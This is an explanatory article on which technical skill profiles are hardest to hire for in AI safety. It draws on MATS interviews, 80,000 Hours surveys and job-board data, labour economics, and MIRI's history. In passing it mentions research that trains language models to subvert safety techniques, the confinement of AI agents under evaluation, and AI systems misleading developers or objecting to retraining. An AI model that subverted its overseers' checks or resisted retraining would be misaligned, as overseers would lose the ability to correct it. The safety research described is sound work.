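# Which technical skill profiles are scarcest in AI safety hiring

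## What does it mean to say that a skill is scarce in AI safety hiring?

Technical AI safety researchers look for ways to keep advanced AI systems from doing harm, whether the systems pursue aims their makers did not intend or people misuse them. Most of the jobs are experimental and involve training a model, probing it, trying to make it misbehave and measuring what happens. Fewer researchers do theoretical work, using mathematics and conceptual argument to reason about systems that may not exist yet. The field is young. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that in 2022 only about 300 people worked on technical ways of reducing existential risks from AI (risks to humanity's survival or long-term future).

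AI safety employers report technical posts they cannot fill, while applicants report that every opening draws hundreds of people with excellent credentials. Both can be right, because "scarce" can mean several things.

### Who hires, and for what

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, run their own safety teams. Examples include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Independent nonprofits such as Redwood Research also study safety, and third-party evaluators such as the nonprofit METR test the companies' models. Some governments have set up institutes for similar work, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Universities including MIT, Cambridge and Berkeley have research groups led by professors who also teach.

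A research scientist chooses questions, scopes projects, designs studies and interprets results. Doing this well depends more on research judgment than on programming, and many people in the field call that judgment "research taste". Most people who lead research have a PhD, according to 80,000 Hours.

Research engineers build and run the software and experiments that machine-learning research depends on. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wants engineers who can try an idea quickly on a toy problem and then run it at scale on a large model. It suggests five to ten or more years of experience building software. The roles of scientist and engineer often overlap. Anthropic advertises both titles in a single posting, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, whose sample projects include training language models to subvert Anthropic's safety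 techniques and seeing how well they succeed.

Infrastructure engineers look after the software and hardware that train, run and store large models across many chips, and the cloud services on which experiments run. When METR (2026) advertised for one, it described a platform that runs many thousands of containers (sealed-off software environments) at once. It required at least eight years of professional work with cloud infrastructure, but listed familiarity with AI safety only as nice to have.

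An evaluation engineer builds, runs and maintains tests of what AI models can do and tend to do. These tests become less useful as models improve. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* (2026) describes the organisation's best-known measure, Time Horizon, as close to saturation, meaning that the newest models are nearing the top of what it can measure. METR is building a successor and trying to run more evaluations, faster and more reliably.

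Security engineers protect models, data and computers from theft, intrusion and insiders. At an organization that evaluates AI, they also have to guard against the AI agents being tested. The job described in METR's *Security Engineer* includes confining those agents and controlling what agents, staff and outsiders can access.

### Openings, empty posts and valuable hires

"We need research engineers" can be a claim about demand (there are many openings), difficulty (the openings stay empty) or value (one more good engineer would achieve a great deal). People often switch between these claims, but one can be true without the others. For example, an organisation with twenty openings may fill them all in a month, while an organisation with one opening may search for a year.

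The claim about value causes the most confusion. In surveys from 2017 and 2018 of leaders of organisations in effective altruism (EA), a movement with close ties to AI safety, the median leader would have given up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire and millions to keep a senior one. Yet the same organisations hired slowly and turned away people who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours, which ran the surveys, tried to explain this in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018): the leaders were valuing people they had already found, trained and learned to trust. The next hire still has to go through all of that, takes up senior staff's time, and may not work out. A small organisation can also absorb only a few newcomers a year, so it gains a lot from a better candidate for one of those places but little from a tenth decent one. Some readers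 who commented on the piece argued that if good applicants exist and the organisation cannot use them, it is short of capacity and "talent constraint" is the wrong name for the problem, and they have a point about the name.

80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* conceded part of this and recommended naming the particular skill that is missing. It also warned that such gaps can close quickly. By 2018, some positions that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier were drawing so many good applicants that employers could not tell the top ones apart.

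A fourth idea, sometimes mixed up with the other three, is that more people ought to be doing this work than anyone is paying for. Economists call this a "social demand shortage", a term later writers took from *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (Arrow and Capron, 1959). AI safety may well have such a shortage, but that is a judgement about how much society should spend, and it does not leave any employer with an unfilled vacancy.

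In hiring, a skill profile is scarce when employers find fewer acceptable candidates than they want to hire at the pay they offer.

### How a post can draw hundreds of applicants and stay empty

That definition depends on what counts as "acceptable." Every employer has a hiring bar, a minimum level of skill and independence below which it would rather leave the post empty. The bar is sometimes fairly concrete. For example, Google DeepMind's safety team once offered a rough test for research engineers, saying that anyone who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours and shared the team's interests was probably worth interviewing.

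Suppose a nonprofit wants to hire three research engineers and receives 400 applications. Four applicants meet its hiring standard, but all four are also talking to other employers, and each has a one in four chance of accepting the nonprofit's offer. The nonprofit would hire one person on average, with a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of hiring nobody. The 396 rejected applicants conclude that the field has plenty of candidates, while the hiring manager, who still has two or three positions to fill, concludes that it has too few.

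If a publicity drive brings in another 400 applicants who all fall below the bar, the hiring manager has more applications to read but no one else to hire. If the nonprofit raises its pay until each of the four applicants who clear the bar has a one in two chance of accepting, it can expect two hires instead of one, but the second would probably otherwise have joined another safety team. The field as a whole gains only when a fifth person clears the bar, an employer lowers it, or the higher pay attracts someone who would otherwise have worked outside AI safety.

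The example assumes that employers can tell who the four are, but in practice interviews miss some able people who cannot yet demonstrate their ability. Even a keen employer rejects most applicants. 80,000 Hours roughly estimates that a typical hiring process takes 1–10% of applicants, so an employer that hired at three times the typical rate would still take only 3–30%.

Employers are reluctant to lower their hiring bar because weaker hires need supervision and supervisors are busy. MATS Research, which runs a training programme for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and heard that many organisations now hire only people who need very little supervision. Such organisations can reject a capable applicant even when they have an open post and the money to fill it.

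### The pay objection

An economist will doubt some of this, because an employer that cannot find enough engineers at $300,000 could offer $400,000. *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines a shortage as a sustained gap between the number of workers employers want and the number available and willing to work "at the prevailing wage and working conditions". Higher pay attracts more workers and leads some employers to hire fewer, so at some level of pay the gap closes. Something like this happened with American pharmacists. Grocery stores added pharmacies and existing pharmacies extended their hours, which led to a shortage. Wages then rose, posts became increasingly hard to fill, and demand for pharmacists fell. On this view, employers who complain of scarcity may only be objecting to how much they would have to pay.

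The standard reply is that pay takes time to work, and the economist Kenneth Arrow showed what follows if demand keeps growing in the meantime. Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, was trying to explain why the United States seemed short of engineers and scientists for much of the period after the Second World War, even as their pay rose. His model covers many linked markets, but the idea survives in one. Let *X* be the number of unfilled posts. Employers want *e* more people each year. For each unfilled post, pay rises by *k* dollars a year, and each extra dollar of pay closes the gap by *m* people. Then the gap changes at the rate

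*dX/dt* = *e* − *k m X*

and settles at *X* = *e*/(*k m*), which is not zero. With invented numbers: if employers want 20 more people every year, pay rises by $500 a year for each unfilled post, and an extra $10,000 closes the gap by ten people, the market settles at 40 unfilled posts with pay climbing by $20,000 a year. Make people half as responsive to pay and it settles at 80 unfilled posts, with pay climbing twice as fast. Nobody in this story is being stingy, exactly. Pay is always chasing a target that keeps moving.

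So a lot depends on *m*, and there are two main reasons to think it is small in AI safety. One is training time. Barnow and colleagues give the example of physicians, whose numbers cannot rise quickly however much hospitals pay, because training takes years. This argument works well for skills that people acquire only by doing safety research. It is weaker for METR's infrastructure engineer, since plenty of people at ordinary technology companies already have eight years of cloud experience, and a high enough salary might attract some of them immediately.

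The other reason is that many people who want to work in this field care about more than money, so 80,000 Hours expects even a large raise to attract few of them. It also worries that big salaries attract people who want the job for the wrong reasons. Raising pay for a new hire is also expensive because fairness can mean raising it for existing staff. If an employer with ten staff on $200,000 each has to offer 10% more to hire an eleventh, and gives everyone else the same raise, the eleventh person costs $220,000 in salary plus $200,000 in raises, a little over twice the original salary. 80,000 Hours still thinks that an organisation short of a particular role should seriously consider paying more for it.

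This reply explains why a gap might last, but it does not excuse an employer who does nothing about it. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (2026), a forum user named Nicolae asked why organisations with money available do not create more jobs when so many strong candidates apply. The manager of the 80,000 Hours job board answered that strong credentials often do not match the particular skills a role needs, and that organisations struggle to absorb more staff. Nicolae replied that technology companies desperate for staff during the COVID-19 pandemic expanded quickly and trained people who were not yet a perfect fit, whereas an employer with 300 good applicants picks the one who needs the least supervision. Nicolae added that organisations that cannot absorb more staff should spend money on managers and training.

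That exchange suggests a practical test, similar to one labour economists already use, based on what employers do. Barnow and colleagues expect employers facing a real shortage to do at least some of the following: advertise more widely, raise pay, lower minimum requirements, train people on the job, or reorganise work. In *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* (2026), for instance, UK AISI asks for a strong software engineer who is interested in security, does not require a career in it, and promises mentorship and a learning budget. An employer might do this because it cannot hire experienced security engineers or because it simply prefers good generalists, and one advert is not enough to tell which.

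### What each kind of evidence can show

Employers' statements are the most specific evidence available. A hiring manager can describe the exact mix of skills they can't find, which government statistics don't capture. But employers have reasons to exaggerate, and workers often respond that employers use the existing workforce badly, so Barnow and colleagues also interviewed unions and other worker organisations. In AI safety, the closest equivalent to those interviews is forum posts by frustrated applicants. MATS describes its own report as a synthesis of interview impressions rather than a quantitative study, and it has a stake in the subject because it trains the people employers are asking for.

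Counting job adverts avoids relying on anyone's impressions, but it measures only demand. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports an average of 63 AI-related roles a month on its job board in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024. Part of that rise may come from the board's staff getting better at finding jobs. Employers often fill senior posts without advertising them, so a count will tend to miss the people who are hardest to hire. Some adverts are also not for actual vacancies. In June 2026 METR still had a "General Expression of Interest" listing from January 2023, with a warning that it might not look at submissions for some time. A careless count would include that listing as a post unfilled for more than three years.

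How long real vacancies stay open is better evidence. Barnow and colleagues consider an increase in the number and duration of vacancies the best sign of a shortage, but note that the United States does not collect these figures for most occupations. Its official categories are also too coarse to separate evaluation engineers from other programmers, since they group all computer programmers together regardless of the languages they know. A long vacancy also may not indicate scarcity, because some employers hire slowly on purpose. For example, METR's usual process for people who express interest includes one to three work tests, one or two interviews and, ideally, a trial of one to four weeks.

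If a skill profile is getting scarcer, its pay should rise faster than pay for similar work elsewhere. A high salary alone is much weaker evidence of scarcity, because safety employers compete with the whole technology industry for good software engineers. Anthropic has advertised its alignment post at $350,000 to $500,000 plus equity, and METR its infrastructure post at $285,548 to $428,581. At UK AISI, most offers for the security post fall between £65,000 and £145,000, and at the top level the institute adds a "technical allowance" of £70,395 to a base salary of £74,605. That a government department nearly doubles the base salary for one kind of worker suggests that the base salary alone was not attracting them. But even with the allowance, UK AISI's pay is well below that of the other two employers, so if it struggles to hire, the cause might be its pay scale rather than a general shortage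 of security engineers.

Rejected offers come closest to the definition of scarcity, because an employer whose offers are repeatedly rejected has found acceptable people but cannot hire them on its terms. Employers seldom publish these numbers, though, and a rejection alone does not show whether the candidate objected to the pay, the location or the work. The same person can also reject several employers. If five organisations make offers to the same engineer and the engineer accepts one, the other four will each record a rejection. A survey of all five will then find four employers who cannot hire, though one additional engineer could fill only one of those posts.

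## Which profiles do employers say are hardest to find, and what do job postings show?

Most of the public evidence on scarce profiles comes from asking employers whom they struggle to find, because employers rarely publish how many of their offers candidates turn down. Many employers put managers or senior researchers first, although people in the field often say research engineers are the hardest to find. Engineers come up often, but some employers don't mention them.

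### People who run experiments

The most detailed ranking comes from MATS. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff held 31 interviews of 30 minutes to two hours with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. They wanted to check the common claim that AI safety is mainly short of research leaders. In the write-up, yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues concluded that the claim was partly right, mostly for mid-sized organisations.

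To describe what employers wanted, they sorted researchers into three archetypes.

Connectors start new research directions by turning a theoretical argument about how AI might become dangerous, or how to make it safe, into something people can test on real models. Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris are examples. Most Connectors can run experiments themselves, but they choose which ones to run based on their own theory of the problem. A new Connector may take a long time to produce anything useful.

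Iterators run experiments well and quickly use what they learn to pick the next one. The best can predict an experiment's result and already know what they will run when chips become free. The study's main example is Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic. Nearly all Iterators first proved themselves in another field, often as engineers in industry or academia.

Amplifiers manage and support research. They know enough to be useful as researchers, but they are best at managing people, running projects or communicating. Few people belong entirely to one type, and the differences blur with experience.

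For each kind of organisation, yams and colleagues ranked the two sorts of people it most wanted:

| Type of organisation | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Small technical safety organisations (under 10 full-time staff) | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Growing technical safety organisations (10–30 full-time staff) | Amplifiers | Iterators |
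| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Safety teams at the frontier companies had a long backlog of experiments they wanted to run, plus questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. They also required very strong software skills in almost every role, because new hires have to work in enormous internal codebases. A small nonprofit usually exists to pursue the idea of one founder, who is its Connector, so it has little use for another. As it approaches 20 staff, the founders can no longer manage everyone, and it starts to need Amplifiers badly. University groups, which aren't in the ranking, also wanted Iterators most, but they valued Connectors more than companies or small nonprofits did.

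The row for independent research has the weakest evidence. Funders told MATS that they already had plenty of talented applicants and would like more proposals along established lines. From this, yams and colleagues inferred that funders would prefer Iterators. The other rows rest on what employers said about their own teams, but the write-up doesn't give the number of interviewees behind each ranking. An even split of the 31 interviewees across four rows would give fewer than eight per row, and some of the 31 were policy experts or social scientists. MATS promised everyone anonymity and published a merged consensus, so readers can't tell whether a view was unanimous or held by a narrow majority.

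Still, the preference for Iterators seems to have lasted. When MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025, with 23 interviews, technical employers again strongly preferred people who can execute quickly on an existing research agenda, though they had become pickier about which ones. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, later commented that the frontier companies wanted something closer to a mix of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with exceptional research judgment. In the interviews, that judgment had emerged as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate.

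The clearest public answer from inside a frontier company comes from Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's team for AGI safety and alignment. In December 2025 the podcast host Robert Wiblin asked him which roles were hardest to fill. Shah said the team had plenty of ideas but had difficulty implementing them. A change meant to make Google's Gemini model safer can unexpectedly damage its other abilities, and someone has to check for that. He said that over the previous year or two the team had come to need more software engineering relative to machine-learning research. It needed more people who are happy to do the obvious thing and get it into the product, and fewer who want to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. Shah still wanted research judgment, partly because the team has to build good tests of whether a safety measure works.

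This is good evidence about one team, but Shah was describing how its needs had changed and did not say how many posts were unfilled. Google DeepMind was also hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI at the time.

### Managers and people who need little managing

In a comment below the 2024 study, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that not all frontier companies want Iterators most. The team had written in April 2024 that managers were its most important hire, that it was struggling to find one, and that the shortage was likely to limit its growth. It wanted someone who had worked in a research or engineering setting, had managed people and projects, and was enthusiastic about the team's research.

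The same commenter thought the study undersold research engineers. They wrote that their team's recent paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, would have been completely impossible without research engineers solving very hard engineering problems. This is one of the strongest public statements of the case for research engineers, although the commenter's team was prioritizing managers over them.

In reply, yams argued that the two findings fit together because a team needs far fewer managers than researchers. Many interviewees wanted roughly 50 Iterators for every ten Amplifiers and only one or two Connectors. One manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. If the manager is responsible for about half of the team's output, they are worth 2.5 to 5 ordinary hires, provided that the organisation can find those Iterators and could not have hired them without the manager.

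Suppose a company wants those 50 Iterators and 10 Amplifiers, and finds 40 and 4. Iterators are scarcer by headcount, because the company is short ten of them and six Amplifiers. Amplifiers are scarcer by proportion, because it has found only 40% of the Amplifiers it wanted and 80% of the Iterators. If each Amplifier can manage five to ten people, the four it found can manage 20 to 40 Iterators, so the ten missing Iterators would have had no manager. A sensible company in this position would stop advertising for Iterators, and its job postings would no longer show the shortage even though it hadn't hired any of the missing ten.

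Too few managers were entering the field to meet demand, and it's less clear why. Plenty of people outside AI safety know how to manage, and ordinary businesses keep training more. yams and colleagues noted that safety organisations often succeed in hiring Amplifiers with little background in the field, while an Iterator from outside can need six months or more of training.

One explanation is that good people managers who also have the necessary research experience are very rare. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, said this in January 2026 on *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, and added that organisations with 10 to 30 staff want Amplifiers most. But employers may be asking for more research experience than the job needs. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), an 80,000 Hours article based on a conversation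 with Kidd, says that a great research manager often does not have to be a great researcher, and that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. The article also attributes the shortage to applicants' preferences, because people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves.

If 80,000 Hours is right, employers could ease part of this shortage by asking for less, as some already have. Google DeepMind separates people managers from research leads, so one person needn't be both, and yams expected Anthropic to do something similar if the lack of managers became severe. By 2024, several growing organisations were looking mainly for people skills in managers and leaving the research vision to existing leaders. They would have liked managers who also had strong research vision, but found that people with strong vision tended to be worse at compromise.

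By late 2025, employers were saying that senior people in general, not just managers, were hard to find. Some employers in the MATS interviews would hire only people who needed little supervision, because a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops. They trusted the word of a known colleague over publications or interviews when judging a candidate's independence. Some said that even a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell a truly independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. A few large organisations could have supervised more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring.

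Like the 2024 study, this one has no counts. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and they included companies, nonprofits, funders, think tanks and government bodies. Teichman conducted and analysed every interview and wrote the report. The study has some support from BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI risk. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes BlueDot's similar conversations, in which hiring managers said the main difficulty was finding people who could own and lead work independently.

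Seniority doesn't identify a technical profile, because an organisation that wants someone who needs no supervision might want an engineer or a research lead. BlueDot described both, along with communications and policy leads, but did not rank them. The engineer it described can make good design decisions about databases, machine-learning pipelines and large codebases, and can turn a vague request into a working system in an unfamiliar setting. This person needs a serious interest in AI safety but not years of experience in it. The employers each had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the salaries of big technology companies, so some of the shortage of strong independent engineers they described must be a shortage of engineers willing to work for nonprofit pay.

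### A survey that named no engineers

80,000 Hours got a quite different answer in 2025 when it surveyed 38 people running organisations that work on making advanced AI go well. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* lists four kinds of people whom these organisations had trouble hiring:

- people who could be great chiefs of staff, which takes a mix of organisation-building skills
- people with policy experience
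- Mandarin speakers
- European citizens who know about AI

Research engineers, security engineers and evaluation engineers are all absent, which seems to conflict with the view that engineers are the field's main bottleneck.

The simplest explanation is the mix of respondents. Three of the four profiles are most obviously useful for policy work, and an organisation that writes policy briefs has no reason to report a shortage of research engineers. 80,000 Hours did not publish the mix, the wording of the questions or the number of leaders who named each profile, so readers cannot separate out the technical employers' answers. Leaders may also have described engineers in many different ways. If five leaders had each asked for a different technical speciality, no speciality would have stood out, whereas leaders who wanted Mandarin speakers would all have given the same answer.

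It is also possible that the leaders found engineers easier to hire than chiefs of staff. In spring 2026, staff at two organisations reported something similar from their own networks. They wrote that research openings often drew dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings often drew five or fewer out of hundreds of applications. The organisations were launching a training programme for managers and operations people, which gave them a reason to emphasise the shortage, and they counted policy research as "research". But they compared qualified applicants, which is closer to the definition of scarcity than anything in the MATS interviews.

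The survey and the late-2025 interviews also seem to disagree about experience, perhaps because they concern different roles. 80,000 Hours said that one to three years of building a relevant skill, plus a course or fellowship, can be enough to get hired, except in technical AI research. Most of the people MATS interviewed were hiring for technical AI research.

### What employers advertise

Job postings offer a check on what employers say, because writing one takes at least some effort. Between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 540 organisations. Each posting has one or more tags for the main skills required, so the shares below overlap.

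| Employer | Postings | Research | Software engineering | Information security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employers | 3,654 | 43% | 21% | 19% |
| AI companies | 645 | 37% | 39% | 49% |
| UK AISI | 215 | 54% | 33% | no figure |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 47% | under 21% | under 21% |

The AI companies in this sample are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, and Anthropic accounts for 253 of the 645 postings. For nonprofits, figures are published only for the three most common tags, which are research, policy (30%) and outreach (21%), so software engineering and information security must both be less common than outreach.

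Across the whole job board, employers ask for research about twice as often as for software engineering, but AI companies ask for information security most often. These companies account for 18% of all postings and 46% of those with the security tag. Excluding them lowers the security share of postings to 12% and the software share to 17%. A third of UK AISI's postings carry the software tag, compared with 12% at the other public institutions on the board.

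The six AI companies and UK AISI account for about 43% of the software postings, so these few large employers matter a great deal to a software engineer looking for safety work. The interviews showed little of the demand for security. The word "security" barely appears in either MATS study, perhaps because MATS asked people who lead safety research, and companies tend to run security as a separate department.

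The management tag is less common, appearing on 14% of postings. Among the 349 postings with titles such as "director", "head" or "chief", 52% have the management tag, 9% the research tag and 3% the software tag. This supports the view that leaders need not be researchers, but only weakly, because the tags record only a job's most important skills. A posting for a director of research engineering might be tagged only "management".

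None of these figures shows how hard a post was to fill, because that depends on how long it stays empty. The average number of empty posts at any moment is roughly the number that open each year multiplied by the time each takes to fill, in years. Over the three years, the board listed 758 postings with the software tag (about 253 a year) and 512 with the management tag (about 171 a year). If, for illustration, a software post took six weeks to fill and a management post took six months, about 29 software posts and 85 management posts would be empty at any given time. Management would then have nearly three times as many vacancies as software, despite having fewer adverts. If the two durations were swapped, software would have more than six times as many vacancies as management, and the board's counts are consistent with either case.

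The board also lists only jobs that 80,000 Hours thinks could do a lot of good, so the mix of jobs in the table may differ from the mix that employers advertised. This matters most for AI companies, because the board is more likely to list a job protecting a model from theft than one improving the company's advertising system. The 49% therefore doesn't mean that half of these companies' vacancies are in security.

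The tags are also coarse. Research engineers have no tag of their own, so their posts might be tagged "research", "software engineering" or both. About a quarter of the research postings also carry the policy tag, so many of those are not technical jobs. The security tag also covers jobs outside engineering, such as a product manager for AI security at Google. One advert may represent several hires, and a job may be counted twice if the employer fails to fill it and advertises it again.

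Some adverts, like METR's standing expression of interest, are for no particular vacancy. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Current openings* listed eight jobs, at least four of which were adverts like this. The count of 3,654 did not exclude such listings. The institute's other listings that month included an engineering lead, a senior software engineer and a research workstream leader. These roles are fairly senior, which is consistent with what MATS heard, but eight listings are too few to support a conclusion.

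### Are research engineers the most-cited bottleneck?

MATS found that employers most want "Iterators", a category that only partly corresponds to research engineers. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution suggested that Iterators were essentially machine-learning engineers, Kidd corrected this to "scientists and engineers". yams said that a research engineer's job suits an Iterator, though its technical requirements differ from a research scientist's. In the 2024 ranking, engineers appear under their own name only once, in second place at organisations with fewer than ten staff. MATS never reported the proportions of engineers and scientists among the Iterators employers want.

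Without that translation, there is less direct evidence of a shortage of engineers, mainly Shah's answer, the comment from Anthropic's interpretability team and one of BlueDot's four sketches. These sources are credible, and two of them come from people who work with research engineers every day. But the Anthropic commenter ranked managers higher, and BlueDot did not rank the profiles it sketched.

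A more defensible claim is that employers want more people who can build and run experiments than people with any other technical profile. The 50-to-10 ratio and the demand for software skills at AI companies and UK AISI both suggest this. When employers discuss which roles are hard to fill, they more often mention managers, or researchers and engineers senior enough to work alone. Both can be true, since an organisation can want many people who run experiments but need a manager or senior hire more urgently.

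Most of these employers seem to have enough money to hire. Kidd reported that hiring managers have the funds and a clear need, but find that candidates don't meet their bar. Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, and one manager there had 18 people reporting to them. On a team like that, a new hire has to be good enough to justify the extra work for their manager, and preferably able to take over some of the managing soon.

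### The trouble with asking current employers

Jamie, a reader of the 2024 study, thought its method was bound to make Connectors look unnecessary. Asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need, Jamie wrote, "feels a bit like asking a company how many CEOs they want." Most small safety organisations already have a founder whose idea they were set up to pursue. Another Connector would be most needed at organisations that haven't been founded yet, which interviews can't cover.

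Kidd's account of the sample strengthens this worry. Kidd said that MATS approached the most senior safety person it could reach at every hiring organisation it could find, though the written report describes a broader group that includes funders and policy experts. A sample of hiring organisations leaves out those that had stopped hiring because they lacked a manager and those that had closed for lack of a leader. yams accepted the point about founders and said that the study had deliberately left out what new organisations would need.

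Another reader pointed out that employers' need for staff is weak evidence of what the staff would achieve. If a hundred people already work on interpretability, the easy discoveries may be gone by the time the next Iterator joins. yams replied that employers were pursuing many different agendas, each of which could probably absorb more than a hundred Iterators if it had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, money. This addresses whether there are enough experiments to run, but not whether they are the right ones. On that question, MATS partly agreed with the critics in its later report, writing that although employers wanted Iterators, producing people who set new agendas might be worth more to the field as a whole.

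Current employers know which posts they cannot fill, but they are a poor guide to what AI safety needs, for the reasons Jamie gave. They are also much less reliable about the future. In 2024, interviewees' predictions about their future needs differed, and MATS has not formally checked how well that year's report held up. Most of the technical organisations interviewed in late 2025 expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments, which would reverse the 2024 ranking.

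The evidence also comes from only a few people. Kidd scoped, managed and edited the 2024 study and gave editorial guidance on the 2025 one. Kidd was also the guest on the podcast, which MATS sponsors, and the named source for the 80,000 Hours article about research managers. 80,000 Hours ran the survey of 38 leaders, operates the job board and employs Wiblin, who interviewed Shah. The claim that managers are scarce appears in both an 80,000 Hours article and a MATS report, but both may reflect the same well-informed person's opinion.

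The interviewees may also overlap. The two MATS studies, the 80,000 Hours survey and BlueDot's conversations add up to at least 102 responses, which would be a large sample for such a small field if they all came from different people. But most respondents are anonymous, and everyone in the three smaller groups could also be among the 38 leaders. The number of different people is between 38 and a little over a hundred, and probably not close to either.

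MATS and BlueDot also have something to gain from particular answers. After its 2024 interviews, MATS decided to favour Iterators in its own programme, partly because they are easier to identify, train and place in jobs than the other types. BlueDot's article ends by recommending BlueDot's course. Neither fact makes the findings wrong, and an organisation that places people in jobs has good reason to find out what employers want. But fewer people publicise a shortage of a skill when no training programme teaches it.

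Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of technical employers since the middle of 2026. The newest evidence is journalism from outside this circle. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reported in November that too few people have the right skills to staff the independent bodies that many American lawmakers want to audit AI companies. A bill in Massachusetts would require an annual audit of each company's compliance and an independent assessment of catastrophic risks about every four months. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for such audits, called the task very demanding but did not think it insurmountable. The bill was still before the legislature, so much of this shortage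 is a forecast about jobs that do not exist yet.

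## How did demand move from theoretical to experimental work?

Employers' preference for people who run experiments is fairly recent. In the mid-2010s, the main organisation specialising in technical alignment research wanted mathematicians and logicians, and its job adverts barely mentioned neural networks.

### When the vacancies were for logicians

That organisation was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders started it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to making such AI safe. By MIRI's account, it spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities of people interested in the problem and made research its main focus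 only in 2013.

MIRI called this research Agent Foundations. It concerns how an ideal reasoner should think and act when it is part of the world it reasons about, is much smaller than that world, and has to reason about itself. One of its central problems shows why MIRI wanted logicians. An AI that can rewrite itself or build a successor should first check that the new version will still be safe, and the most reliable check would be a mathematical proof. But if the successor reasons from the same axioms, the original has to prove, in effect, that those axioms never lead to false conclusions. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove even its own consistency. MIRI wanted to know how much a reasoner could still justifiably trust a copy of itself.

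MIRI's job adverts reflected the problem it was working on. In about February 2014, MIRI announced that it was "as always" seeking maths researchers, and told them to apply for a research workshop rather than directly for the job. *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference* (2016) advertised a job at MIRI implementing a programming language within that same language, as a step towards software that can prove theorems about software much like itself. Applicants needed experience of functional programming, preferably in a language such as Coq or Lean, where a program can also serve as a proof. MIRI expected the work to take several years and to be mostly solitary.

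There were very few of these jobs, and few people could do them. Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, later wrote in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) that MIRI had known how to speed up its research only with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician" and had needed new hires to match its research taste extremely closely.

### MIRI turns to engineers, then away from research

The first move away from hiring mathematicians happened at MIRI, before large language models were useful for much. In 2017 MIRI said it was interested in hiring exceptional software engineers. By November 2018 it had research projects that involved building software to test its theoretical ideas. The most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn, with a method that would produce more transparent systems.

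Soares wanted programmers as good as Google's better engineers and did not ask for a PhD, a background in machine learning or research experience. But these engineers would do much the same research by other means. They would write a lot of Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers, and Soares warned that anyone bored by MIRI's mathematics would probably be bored by the new work too.

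MIRI planned to add about ten research staff in two years. By the end of 2019 it had added eight, and a ninth, due in February, would bring the research team to 20. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

MIRI then scaled back. It kept the separate Agent Foundations team at the same size, and often suggested that researchers and engineers who did not fit its unusual needs apply to Redwood Research. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT made politicians and the public more willing to discuss the risk of extinction, MIRI made policy and communications its priorities, to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that research was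 MIRI's greater strength and that it should hire more people to do experiments.

In mid-2024 MIRI parted ways with the Agent Foundations team. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski described being out of work for more than a month, applying for grants and jobs, and opening a Patreon account for donations. Several former MIRI researchers sought money through a new group called AFFINE, but it received relatively little, according to a comment under *MIRI updates*, and they seemed likely to keep applying separately. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) hoped to hire communications specialists and technical governance researchers.

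MIRI could have afforded to keep its theorists, since it expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. In the comments on *MIRI updates*, someone at MIRI explained that its leaders did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it. The commenter personally thought it was good that the research existed.

### What language models changed

Meanwhile, most of the field had developed around machine learning. In 2018 Soares counted only three other teams dedicated to technical alignment, at the University of California, Berkeley, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018) linked to a podcast about how machine-learning engineers could get into AI safety. So some people were encouraging engineers to join the field years before ChatGPT, but the engineers had little to experiment on.

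The difficulty, as Soares explained, is that some alignment problems may not arise until a system reasons about the real world. The chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo reason only about a board. However well AlphaGo plays, it has no way to mislead its developers about its intentions or to object to retraining.

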